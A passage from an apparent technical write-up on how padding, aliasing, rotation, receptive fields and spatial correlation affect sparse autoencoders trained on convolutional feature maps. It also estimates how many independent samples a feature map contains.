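Blurring only partly fixes the problem. In a revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss tested blurred networks on images unlike those in the training set and found that a one-pixel shift could still change the top prediction up to 20% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps, which can create new fine detail after the blur. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) also argues that blurred pooling is not equivariant in theory, and proposes a version that is. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead chooses which samples to keep based on the signal itself. In Zhang's example, a rule that always keeps the set with the larger values would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 for both versions of the signal. The 2020 paper's tests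 used images that wrap around, so they don't address the border problem. InceptionV1 has none of these corrections.

For an SAE, aliasing means that one striped texture can produce several different channel vectors, depending on how the stripes line up with the sampling grid. The dictionary may need more atoms to cover them. But aliasing does not make the distribution of vectors differ between positions. Neighbouring positions are one stride apart, and shifting the image by one stride shifts the feature map by one position, apart from border effects. Over many photographs, stripes line up with the grid in every possible way at every position. If photographs were stationary and had no borders, a strided network would still produce identically distributed vectors at every position.

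### Padding and absolute position

Padding makes positions differ. Alsallakh and colleagues showed how by feeding an image of zeros to their traffic-light detector. The first layer's output was constant because the image and the padding were both zero. The layer's bias made that constant nonzero, so the zeros padded around it formed an edge, and the second layer's output differed in a border one position wide. The border thickened with each layer, and from about the eighth layer it spread inwards as visible lines.

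The detector could miss traffic lights that fell on these lines. In one road scene, it gave a clearly visible light a score of 7%, far below the cutoff for a detection. Moving the image up or down made the score high again. With mirrored pixels as padding instead of zeros, the detector found lights in the former blind spots.

Padding can also be uneven. A 3×3 kernel that moves two pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image with one ring of zeros covers the zeros on the left but never reaches those on the right. At 225 pixels it covers both. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers at 225 pixels, adding a row and column of constant padding but no new image content. Accuracy improved slightly for all five, rising from 75.65% to 76.01% for ResNet-50, and the learned kernels became much more symmetric.

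Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether position can be read from the features of ordinary classifiers. They froze VGG16 and ResNet-152 and trained a small readout to produce the same target for every image, such as a ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. On natural images, the rank correlation between output and target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. A readout trained directly on pixels scored 0.01. On a plain white image, which contains no clues such as sky or grass, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.99.

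Most of these readouts used a 3×3 kernel, which can compare neighbouring positions. A 1×1 readout uses one position at a time, as a per-position SAE does, and still scored 0.54 on VGG16. However, it used features from five depths, while an SAE usually uses features from one. Deeper layers held more position information. With a 3×3 readout, the score rose from 0.10 for the first block of VGG16 to 0.66 for the fifth.

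Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.38. This suggested that padding was a main source of the signal, but it left some of the signal unexplained, and the network had not been trained to run without padding. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) also reports that the position information is in the channels and remains after averaging over the grid. If so, position is available in the same space where an SAE learns its directions.

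In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about unpadded networks. They trained small classifiers to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom, and a second test set swapped these heights.

| Border handling | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
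|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, same output size | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zero padding, enlarged output | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The unpadded network relied entirely on height. It could do so because fewer placements of an unpadded kernel cover a pixel near the border, so a pattern there may be missing from the output. Height can therefore be read from the feature map as a whole, but not from any single vector, because each vector is computed from real pixels only, with the same weights at every position. For a per-position SAE, the relevant finding is that of Islam and colleagues. Likewise, in the last row of the table, the enlarged output made the classifier insensitive to height, but vectors near the output's edge still depend on zeros.

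The border's influence can in principle reach every position in a 224-pixel image. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square and surrounded it with increasingly wide black margins. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two placements with a margin of 128 pixels, and no pixel of a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the border. A network with a receptive field only 33 pixels wide failed far from the border. Because these networks were trained to classify position, their success doesn't show how large the influence is in an ordinary classifier.

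In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) counted the padding-aware filters in three ordinary classifiers. For each filter, they compared the distribution of its outputs along each border with that in the centre. Any edge detector responds to the edge of the padding, so they also required the border values to stand out from the most extreme values in the centre. About 2% of filters passed, including 58 (1.7%) in InceptionV1. A slightly looser cutoff raised the count for ResNet-50 from 81 to 193. In the examples they examined in detail, the effect disappeared when they replaced the zeros with reflected pixels.

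### Border atoms

A few dozen such filters could be enough for the SAE to learn atoms that encode position. If padding adds roughly the same vector to every position along the left border, the SAE can lower its error on every photograph by learning an atom for that vector. The atom would be active at 28 of the 784 positions in mixed3b, or 3.6%, which is frequent for a sparse code. The SAE could also split an existing feature by position, with one atom for grass and another for grass at the bottom border.

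Smaller grids have a larger share of their positions on the border. The outer ring makes up 14% of positions at mixed3b and 49% on a 7×7 grid. ConvNeXt, whose 7×7 feature maps several SAE studies use, is an extreme case because its kernels are also 7×7. In its last stage, the kernel extends into the padding at 48 of the 49 positions, all but the center.

A simple way to look for position atoms is to average each atom's coefficient at each position over N images:

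A_m[p] = (1/N) Σ_n Z_n[p, m].

An atom with no preference for position gives a flat map of activation rates. Because different photographs are independent, the error of each entry is easy to estimate. If an atom is active 1% of the time, its measured rate at one position over 10,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so a rate of 3% along one border would stand out.

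An atom for sky will also have an uneven map, so unevenness alone does not prove that an atom encodes position. A sky atom's map should change gradually from top to bottom, while a border atom's should show sharp lines like those Alsallakh and colleagues saw. A blank image provides another test, because its code would be the same everywhere without padding, so any variation must come from the padding. The most direct test is to take two overlapping crops of a large photograph, offset by 40 pixels, so that the same patch lands five positions apart at mixed3b. A sky atom will move with the sky, while a border atom will stay at the border. Aliasing cannot explain any difference between the crops, because the offset is a whole number of strides. The studies of individual filters don't show how many border atoms a trained SAE has.

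One remedy is to leave out the outer positions, as the Activation Atlas did. This removes the strongest effects, but while it discards little of the data on a 28×28 grid, it discards about half on a 7×7 grid. It also leaves the SAE untrained on border vectors, so its codes there will be unreliable.

Another correction is to subtract a separate mean at each position instead of one mean for the whole table. This removes any constant vector that padding adds, but it also removes the average content at each position, which can create a position dependence that the network did not have. Suppose sky has strength 10 wherever it appears, and fills 60% of the top row and 5% of the bottom row. The position means contain sky at strengths 6 and 0.5. After subtraction, a patch of sky has strength 4 at the top and 9.5 at the bottom, and a treetop in the top row has sky at strength −6. Since coefficients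 cannot be negative, the SAE may need a new atom for the absence of sky.

Taking the means from noise or randomly placed textures would avoid this problem, but no fixed correction can completely remove the border effect, because the effect of padding depends on the values next to it. In the 5×5 example, the edge kernel gave −3 at the right border because the pixels there were bright. With dark pixels, it would have given 0.

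### Rotated patterns

Convolution shares weights across positions but not orientations, so rotating a curve generally changes its channel vector, whereas moving it does not, apart from the effects above. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) describe how a network can become insensitive to rotation by learning rotated copies of a filter in separate channels and combining them. An ordinary SAE may therefore need a separate atom for each orientation, and nothing in its loss links these atoms.

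Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a dictionary that records these links. It learns to predict, from one channel vector in mixed3b, the vectors at the corresponding point in 32 versions of the image (16 rotations, each with and without a flip). Each atom has one block per version. Rotating the image corresponds to rearranging the blocks, so two atoms that match after a rearrangement detect the same pattern at different orientations. Comparing an atom with rearranged copies of itself shows its symmetry. Atoms for curves matched themselves only after a full turn, while an atom for lines also matched after half a turn.

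Gorton used this comparison to group atoms into families, such as curves or corners, and found the families better separated than those of a standard SAE. Gorton judged the separation by looking at two-dimensional plots, without a numerical score. The method still uses a separate atom for each orientation, and each atom is 32 times as long. A circular mask kept the sampled points away from the borders, where rotation would have mixed in padding effects.

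Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, try to avoid the extra atoms. Their SAE learns to give an image and its rotated copies the same code, and reconstructs the activation for the upright version. A separately trained matrix M, applied once per quarter turn, converts that reconstruction into the activation for the rotated image. A second matrix handles flips. This can work only if rotating the image has a nearly linear effect on the activations, so they measured how much of the variance in the rotated activations M explains. The last column of the table gives the variance explained if one assumes that rotation changes nothing.

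| Images | Network | Learned matrix | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Convolutional autoencoder | 99.3% | 17.6% |
| Shapes | Fully connected autoencoder | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| Shapes | Image transformer | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Galaxies | ConvNeXt | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Blood cells | Image transformer | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On the synthetic shapes, M explained over 97% of the variance in all three networks, with or without flips. The last column is just as important because it shows that M accounts for nearly all of the explained variance in the convolutional autoencoder, while the transformer barely responds to rotation.

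Erdogan and Lucic then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict properties of the image from the SAE's output. Probes on Equivariant SAEs were the most accurate on all three datasets, even against ordinary SAEs with four times as many atoms. For galaxies and blood cells, this is partly because the task favors a code that ignores orientation. A galaxy's type, for example, does not depend on its orientation. The shapes dataset is a fairer test because some of its questions concerned position and orientation.

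Reconstruction generally got worse on the galaxies, the blood cells and the transformer's activations for shapes, but on the two autoencoders it was better than with ordinary SAEs of the same size. Probes can improve even when reconstruction gets worse, which is a reason not to rank dictionaries by reconstruction error alone.

The galaxy experiment is closest to usual practice on feature maps because it trained SAEs on individual channel vectors from a convolutional network. Assuming no change already explained 91% of the variance, and the matrix added only three percentage points. Quarter turns are also a coarse set of rotations, so a curve tilted by 30 degrees could still need its own atom.

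## How much of the image do neighbouring positions share?

Two channel vectors from the same photograph can depend on each other because the network may compute them partly from the same pixels, and because different parts of a photograph often look alike even when they share no pixels. The kernel sizes and strides determine how many pixels the vectors share.

### Receptive-field arithmetic

If neighbouring positions of a layer's input are j pixels apart, a kernel k positions wide adds (k − 1)·j pixels to the receptive field. If the kernel moves s positions at a time, the stride becomes s·j. Starting from a single pixel, with a field of r = 1 and a stride of j = 1, each layer applies two updates in turn:

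r ← r + (k − 1)·j

j ← s·j.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the result for L layers as a single sum,

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1)·s₁s₂⋯sₗ₋₁,  l = 1, …, L.

Pooling layers enlarge the receptive field in the same way as convolutions, while 1×1 kernels do not enlarge it. If a network has parallel branches with aligned centres, the branch with the largest receptive field determines the combined size. The kernels and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list for InceptionV1 give the following receptive fields up to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

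| Layer | Kernel width | Growth (pixels) | Field (pixels) | Stride (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 6 × 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Max-pooling | 3 | 2 × 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 2 × 4 | 19 | 4 |
| Max-pooling | 3 | 2 × 4 | 27 | 8 |
| mixed3a, 5×5 branch | 5 | 4 × 8 | 59 | 8 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 5 | 4 × 8 | 91 | 8 |

Adjacent positions at mixed3b are 8 pixels apart, so their receptive fields share 83 of 91 pixels of width, or 91%. The overlap shrinks to three pixels of width at eleven steps apart and to none at twelve. The receptive field of a position near the centre of the 28×28 grid overlaps those of 528 of the other 783 positions.

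Only 96 of the 480 channels at mixed3b have a field this wide. The 1×1 branch keeps the 59-pixel field of mixed3a, and the 3×3 and pooling branches reach 75 pixels, so a single channel vector combines information from regions of different sizes.

The receptive field is 235 pixels wide at mixed4b, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. At mixed5b it is 715 pixels wide, so even a corner position's field contains the whole image. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for the later Inception-ResNet-v2. If every pixel in the field mattered equally, all 49 vectors of a late feature map would describe the same thing.

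### The effective receptive field

Pixels near the middle of the receptive field matter more because they have more paths to the output. In one dimension, with kernels three wide and all weights equal to 1, two layers multiply the five pixels in the field by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. After 20 layers the field is 41 pixels wide, and the central pixel has about 377 million paths to the output, compared with one for the pixel at each end.

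Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the general shape. If we divide each kernel by the sum of its weights, the influence of the pixel at distance t is the probability that n independent random steps add up to t. With equal weights, one step is uniform over k values and has variance (k² − 1)/12. The variances add, and by the central limit theorem the sum is roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation

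σ = √( n(k² − 1)/12 ).

For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, σ is 3.65 pixels. About 96% of the influence along one axis comes from the middle 15 of the 41 pixels. In two dimensions, the central 15×15 square covers 13% of the field and accounts for about 92% of the influence. This central part is the effective receptive field.

The effective receptive field's width, σ, grows with the square root of depth, while the full field's width grows in proportion to depth. Going from 20 to 80 layers doubles σ to 7.3 pixels but almost quadruples the full field's width to 161 pixels, so the effective field's share of that width falls by about half.

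If the input pixels were independent and had equal variance, these weights would give two outputs d pixels apart a correlation of approximately

exp(−d² / 4σ²).

In the 20-layer example, receptive fields 10 pixels apart share 76% of their width, but the correlation is only 0.15. Fields 20 pixels apart still share half their width, but the correlation is below 0.001. For adjacent positions the correlation is 0.98, so the smaller effective field makes little difference to immediate neighbours.

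The same sum gives a rough estimate for mixed3b. With strides, each layer contributes j²(k² − 1)/12 to the variance, where j is the stride of its input. If we treat max-pooling as averaging, σ along the longest path is about 17 pixels, or two grid positions. The correlation from overlap would then be 0.95 for adjacent positions and 0.4 at four steps. At eight steps it would be only 0.03, although the full fields still share 30% of their width. These values assume equal positive weights and independent pixels, and neither assumption holds in practice.

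Luo and colleagues' derivation covers a stack of linear layers with one channel and a stride of one. The layers all have the same kernel or, if the weights are random with mean zero, the same weight variance up to a constant factor. In the random case, the Gaussian describes the variance of each pixel's influence, because positive and negative influences cancel on average. With ReLUs, the derivation also requires that which units are active be independent of the weights. The central limit theorem guarantees only the overall shape, so individual pixels can deviate from it.

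In simulations with random weights, the effective receptive field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides make it grow much faster. Tomasini and colleagues show that it grows exponentially with depth if each layer averages over its kernel and uses a stride equal to the kernel's width. Luo and colleagues also find that skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, make the effective receptive field narrower.

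### Effective fields in trained networks

Training can widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network with a full field of 505 pixels to label street scenes. The effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 afterwards, still only 30% of the full width.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the receptive field by covering parts of the image. For each channel, they took the photographs that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering an 11×11 patch in a different place in each copy. They then mapped how much covering each patch changed the activation. The table gives their results for a network with the AlexNet architecture trained to classify scenes. The strides and the shared widths of adjacent positions are calculated from the architecture and the field sizes.

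| Layer | Stride | Full field | Measured field | Shared width, full | Shared width, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 8 | 19 | 17.8 | 58% | 55% |
| pool2 | 16 | 67 | 37.4 | 76% | 57% |
| conv3 | 16 | 99 | 52.1 | 84% | 69% |
| conv4 | 16 | 131 | 60.0 | 88% | 73% |
| pool5 | 32 | 195 | 72.0 | 84% | 56% |

At pool5, the full fields of all 36 positions share pixels, but the measured fields of positions three steps apart don't overlap. The fields of adjacent positions overlap by more than half their width at every layer. Measured fields were nearly the same size in a second network, trained on ImageNet. Because the experiment used only the strongest activations and small patches, it could miss weak influences from further away.

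How much of the image influences a position depends more on kernel size than on depth. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured how much each pixel of 50 photographs, enlarged to 1,024 pixels a side, contributed to the central position of the last feature map. The smallest central square containing half of the total contribution was about 183 pixels wide in ResNet-101 and 202 in ResNet-152, which has 51 more layers. It was about 673 pixels wide in RepLKNet-31, whose kernels span up to 31 positions on the feature map. The scores use a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates weak contributions, so the true influence is probably more concentrated in all three networks. *PeLK* (2024) presents wider areas of influence for a network with even larger kernels.

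Luo and colleagues' formula implies that ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels spread influence about 2.4 times as far as 3×3 kernels at the same depth and strides. Overlap estimates from ResNets would therefore be too low for ConvNeXt.

### From shared pixels to correlation

The outputs at two positions can be uncorrelated even when the positions share many pixels. Suppose the pixels in the earlier 5×5 example are independent with equal variance. The brightness kernel has nine weights of 1, and its outputs at neighbouring positions have a correlation of 2/3. The edge kernel has weights −1, 0, 1 in each row, and its outputs at horizontally neighbouring positions have a correlation of 0 because no pixel has a nonzero weight in both placements. At positions two steps apart horizontally, the correlation is 1/3 for the brightness kernel and −1/2 for the edge kernel.

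*Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) isolated the effect of overlap by feeding independent input values to networks with random weights. Neighbouring outputs were correlated in a single-layer network, and more strongly in a five-layer network with ReLUs. Training can increase this correlation by making the kernels smoother. Tomasini and colleagues found that in VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the kernels of every layer except the first came to respond mostly to slow variations across space. Such kernels resemble the brightness kernel more than the edge kernel, so overlap should make neighbouring outputs more alike.

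Positions whose receptive fields share no pixels are also correlated, because brightness and colour change slowly over most of a photograph and objects extend over many positions. A dog 160 pixels wide spans 20 positions at mixed3b. The receptive fields at its two ends share no pixels, but both may contain the same fur in the same light.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the correlation between positions in the first layer. Colour values ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left it almost unchanged, while trained filters reduced it to about 0.2. First-layer kernels in VGG and ResNet are 3 and 7 pixels wide, so vectors ten pixels apart share no input, and the remaining correlation must come from the photographs.

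The trained filters reduce correlation because they respond weakly to the gradual variations that distant pixels share. Chowers and Weiss proved that in a simple linear network, long training would remove all correlation between positions. One assumption of the proof is that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which is not true of photographs. Trained networks removed much, but not all, of the correlation.

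Neighbouring positions can be dependent even if their correlation is zero. Suppose half of all neighbouring pairs lie in smooth sky, where an edge filter gives 0 at both positions. The other half lie in a texture, where each output is 2 or −2 with equal probability, independently of its neighbour. The correlation is zero because the signs are unrelated, but the outputs are dependent because their magnitudes are always equal. Applying a ReLU raises the correlation to 1/3. Chowers and Weiss measured the first layer's output before the ReLU, so their figure of 0.2 may understate the dependence in the vectors that SAEs usually receive.

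Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found this kind of dependence in the second convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. They compared positions four steps apart, where the filters overlapped by less than 20% but the full receptive fields still shared 19 of their 51 pixels of width. The squared outputs remained correlated, for some channels more strongly in one direction than another. Dividing each output by a measure of the activity around it reduced the dependence for 2,032 of the 2,048 pairs of a channel and one of eight surrounding positions. In the third layer, positions depended on each other much less on average.

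Shomron and Weiser (2018), in *Spatial Correlation and Value Prediction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the opposite trend with depth, using a different measure. They divided each channel's grid into small windows and counted those where every activation was zero after the ReLU. On average over AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, 66% of zeros were in all-zero 2×2 windows and 47% were in all-zero 3×3 windows. Zeros were more clustered in deeper layers. If zeros were placed independently with the same probability everywhere, 87% of all activations would have to be zero for 66% of zeros to be in all-zero 2×2 windows, and only 33% of zeros would then be in all-zero 3×3 windows.

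This clustering can come from the content of the whole photograph as well as from nearby positions. A channel that detects wheels may be zero everywhere in a photograph of a lake, which fills every window with zeros. Deeper channels tend to respond to more specific things, so they may be zero across whole photographs more often. This could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

### Measuring autocorrelation

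To separate these effects, we need the correlation between channel vectors as a function of distance, which is their spatial autocorrelation. Let μ be the mean channel vector over all positions and photographs. For an offset of δ positions, the autocorrelation is

ρ(δ) = E[(x_p − μ) · (x_{p+δ} − μ)] / E[‖x_p − μ‖²],

where the averages run over photographs and over the positions p for which p + δ is still on the grid. It is 1 at zero distance and about 0 if the vectors are unrelated. If the mean squared length differs between positions, the denominator should use the positions that appear in the pairs.

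Chowers and Weiss's definition does not subtract the mean, but subtracting it is essential after a ReLU. If each channel is independently 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average product of two independent values is 1 and the average square is 2. Without centring, the ratio is therefore 0.5 even though the values are uncorrelated.

A measurement on mixed3b could use the following steps:

1. Run several thousand photographs through the network and compute μ.
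2. For each photograph, average the products for horizontal, vertical and diagonal offsets separately.
3. Combine the photographs, and use the variation between them for the error bars.
4. Shuffle the positions within each photograph and repeat the calculation.

Shuffling keeps every vector in its own photograph but removes any effect of distance, so ρ is then the same at every offset, apart from noise. If ρ were 0.6 for neighbours and 0.15 after shuffling, the 0.15 would reflect what any two positions in a photograph share, such as its subject or lighting. The remaining 0.45 would come from the neighbours being close together.

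A further control is to pair position p in one photograph with position p + δ in another. The result should be zero if the mean vector is the same at every position. A positive value would reveal fixed layouts, such as sky at the top, or border effects from padding.

The measurement is also worth repeating with each centred vector scaled to length 1, because a few large activations could otherwise dominate the average. Features may also differ greatly in spatial range. A grass feature can be active across half the grid, while a curve detector may be active at only a few neighbouring positions. Computing the autocorrelation of each SAE coefficient separately would show this difference, which an average over all channels hides.

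Existing evidence shows that neighbouring positions depend on each other, but there seems to be no published curve of how quickly their correlation falls with distance in mixed3b or any other deep layer of a trained convolutional classifier. Neighbour measurements do exist for DINOv2, an image transformer. Without such a curve for the convolutional layers where researchers train SAEs, we cannot reliably convert a number of positions into a number of independent samples.

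### What one channel vector describes

Receptive fields grow with depth, so each position's activation vector describes a larger part of the image in later layers. In InceptionV1's first layer, one vector describes a 7×7 pixel patch, enough for an edge or a change of colour. At mixed3b, the receptive field is large enough for a curve or a small head. In the last layers it can include most of a scene, although the centre usually has the most influence.

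The features also change with depth. Zhou and colleagues asked workers to name what each channel responded to, and found mostly simple elements and colours in early layers, with more objects and scenes in later ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared labelled image regions with the channels of a scene-trained network that had 13 convolutional layers. Channels in the last layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part, against 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

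Neighbouring vectors in an early layer may therefore describe different pieces of one object, while those in a late layer may describe the whole object from slightly different centres. A single object can then activate a late-layer SAE atom at several positions. At AlexNet's pool5, for example, each cell of the 6×6 heat map is 32 pixels wide, but the measured receptive fields are 72 pixels wide. An object the size of one cell could fall at least partly within the fields of about three positions along each axis, and so activate up to nine cells.

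A cell can be active even when the feature is outside that cell's 32-pixel square. This may be why the landing-gear atom that Sharma found in ConvNeXt is sometimes active near the engines, though the atom could also respond to engines. One can find which pixels matter by covering parts of the photograph and recording the change in the atom's coefficient, as Zhou and colleagues did for channels.

Heat maps can also be too small. A classifier can often recognise a bird from its head, so a map of the evidence for the bird's class may leave out the body. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, studied this problem with class activation maps, which sum the channels of the last feature map, weighted by the classifier's weights for one class. They scored each network by how often a box drawn around the map matched the labelled bird. Maps from RepLKNet reached 91%, compared with an earlier result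 of 73% for a ResNet.

Yasuki and Taki conclude that a larger effective field is not the main reason for this improvement. When they used the first principal component of the feature map in place of the class map, RepLKNet scored 93.6%, ConvNeXt 83.3%, and SLaK, which has kernels up to 51 positions wide, only 30.5%. RepLKNet's component closely followed the outline of the bird, ConvNeXt's spread somewhat beyond it, and SLaK's often covered only small regions or parts of the background. A large field lets a channel vector describe distant pixels, but how well its heat map matches an object also depends on what the network has learned to represent at each position.

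## How many independent samples does a feature map contain?

The effective sample size of a set of correlated samples is the number of independent samples that would estimate a given quantity equally precisely, so it depends on the quantity. The simplest such quantity is a mean, such as an SAE's average loss or the rate at which one atom fires.

### The variance of a mean

Suppose we take m positions from a photograph and record one number at each, such as the SAE's loss there. Each number has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by m². There are m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

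Var(mean) = (σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The average of m_eff independent numbers would have variance σ²/m_eff. Setting the two equal gives

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, this equals m, and if ρ is 1, it equals 1. For any positive ρ, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many positions we take.

| Positions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
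| 49 | 33 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 784 | 89 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Different photographs are independent, so their effective sample sizes add. A fixed number of vectors therefore provides many more independent samples when spread over many photographs. With ρ = 0.1, Gorton's 12.8 million vectors, ten from each of 1.28 million photographs, are equivalent to about 6.7 million independent samples. Taking all 784 positions from about 16,300 photographs would give the same number of vectors, but they would be equivalent to only 161,000 independent samples, 42 times fewer.

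If the number of photographs is fixed instead, extra positions still help, with diminishing returns. Sharma had 8,000 training photographs. At ρ = 0.1, keeping all 49 positions per photograph gives about 68,000 effective samples, while keeping ten would give about 42,000. Even 68,000 is only about eight effective samples for each of the SAE's 8,192 atoms.

If Gorton stored ten positions per photograph, the same formula gives 5.3 independent samples per photograph. If Gorton drew new positions on each pass, the draws would eventually cover nearly the whole map, which raises the figure to at most 9.9. Bozoukov's ten largest vectors probably provide fewer independent samples than ten random ones, because large activations tend to come from the same object.

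### Correlation that falls with distance

In a real feature map, nearby positions are usually more strongly correlated than distant ones. If ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between positions i and j, the general formula is

m_eff = m² / Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

This is the earlier formula with ρ replaced by the average correlation over all pairs of different positions in the whole map. With this ρ, the formula also works for positions drawn at random.

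A common model is ρ(d) = exp(−d/r), where d is the distance between two positions and r is the range, the distance at which the correlation has fallen to 0.37. On a large grid, the correlations of one position with all the others, including itself, add up to about 2πr². The map is then worth about HW/(2πr²) samples. On a grid as small as mixed3b's, it is worth somewhat more, because positions near the border have fewer neighbours. Summing over all pairs on the 28×28 grid gives these values:

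| Range r (positions) | Average ρ | 10 random positions | All 784 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 9.5 | 131 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 8.1 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 5.6 | 12 |

With r = 2, Gorton's design would provide the equivalent of 10.4 million independent samples, and the 16,300 complete maps about 610,000. The ratio between them falls from 42 to 17.

This model assumes that distant positions are unrelated, but positions anywhere in a photograph may share its lighting or subject. If the correlation falls towards 0.05 instead of zero, the complete map with r = 2 is equivalent to 13 independent samples instead of 37. Weak correlation across the whole photograph can affect this number more than strong correlation between neighbours.

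Vallejos and Osorio (2014), in *Effective Sample Size of Spatial Process Models*, use a different definition from spatial statistics. If R is the matrix of correlations and **1** is a column of ones, their effective sample size is

**1**ᵀ R⁻¹ **1**.

This measures the precision of the best weighted average, which gives less weight to redundant observations. The two definitions agree when all correlations are equal, but can differ otherwise. For example, if a sample contains two independent observations and an exact copy of the first, the best weighted average ignores the copy, so the effective sample size is 2. A plain average counts the first observation twice, which lowers the effective sample size to 1.8. The SAE's training loss weights all samples equally, so the plain-average definition is the relevant one here.

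Vallejos and Osorio also show that the effective sample size depends heavily on the pattern of correlation. For 100 observations that all have correlation 0.5 with one another, it is 1.98. If the observations instead lie along a line, with correlation 0.5 between neighbours and halving with each further step, their formula gives 34.

Positive correlation can even make some quantities easier to estimate. The difference between two neighbouring values has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which shrinks as the correlation ρ grows. Acosta and Vallejos (2018), in *Effective sample size for spatial regression models*, give an example where this makes the effective sample size larger than the actual one. Their model estimates a mean together with the effect of a variable that alternates between −1 and 1 along a line. With 100 observations and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, their formula gives an effective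 sample size of 166. The effective sample size of a feature map therefore depends on what is being estimated.

### A theorem for satellite images

Training an SAE selects one dictionary from many, so it is not enough to know how precisely the samples estimate one fixed average. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (Young, 2026) studies this problem for classifiers that label pixels. Its theorem bounds the gap between error on the sampled pixels and true error, for every classifier in a class at once. With N independent samples, the gap is at most about √(v/N), ignoring constants and logarithms, where v is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

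Young proves that an n×n image with correlation range r acts like n²/r² independent samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof has three steps:

1. Keep single pixels separated by gaps of width g in both directions, and discard the rest.
2. Replace the kept pixels with independent ones, one at a time. Young assumes that dependence between regions falls exponentially with g/r, so a gap of about r·log n makes the total effect of these replacements negligible.
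3. Apply the usual theorem for independent samples to the kept pixels, of which there are about n²/(r² log² n).

Keeping single pixels gives a better bound than keeping small squares. Squares would average out some of the noise, but fewer of them fit in the image, and averaging over them makes the set of possible loss functions more complex.

Young shows that no method can do much better by constructing an image from r×r tiles. All pixels in a tile have the same features and label, and different tiles are independent, so the n² pixels contain only about n²/r² separate observations. In the worst case, the expected error of any learning algorithm exceeds that of the best classifier by at least r√v/(12n).

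In simulations with 500×500 images, the effective sample size scaled as r^−1.78, close to the predicted r^−2. The sample size itself differed from n²/r² by roughly a factor of ten, so the theorem is useful for estimating how the sample size scales but not for calculating its exact value.

Young also tested 43 satellite image tiles, training a classifier on the left third of each tile and using it to label most of the rest. Young cut each test region into squares, resampled the squares 500 times, and converted the variation in the error rate into an effective sample size. The effective sizes ranged from 91 to 11,915 for test regions of 112,000 to 158,000 pixels. They fell as a power of square size, with exponents between −1.6 and −1.9 in the four tiles plotted.

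This supports the theorem less directly than the simulations do, because it varies the size of the squares rather than the correlation range of the image. Across tiles, effective sample size is only loosely related to range. One Arizona tile has a range of 10.7 pixels and an effective sample size of 2,355, while another has 43.3 pixels and 4,269. Young measured the range of a vegetation index, but the theorem depends on the range of the classifier's errors, which can be much shorter. For an SAE, one should likewise measure the autocorrelation of both the loss and the activations.

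### From classifiers to dictionaries

Young's theorem applies to classifiers with finite VC dimension, whose loss at each pixel is 0 or 1. It does not cover SAEs, because an SAE outputs a vector of real numbers and its squared error has no upper limit. A bound on the loss also wouldn't show that the atoms are correct, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well.

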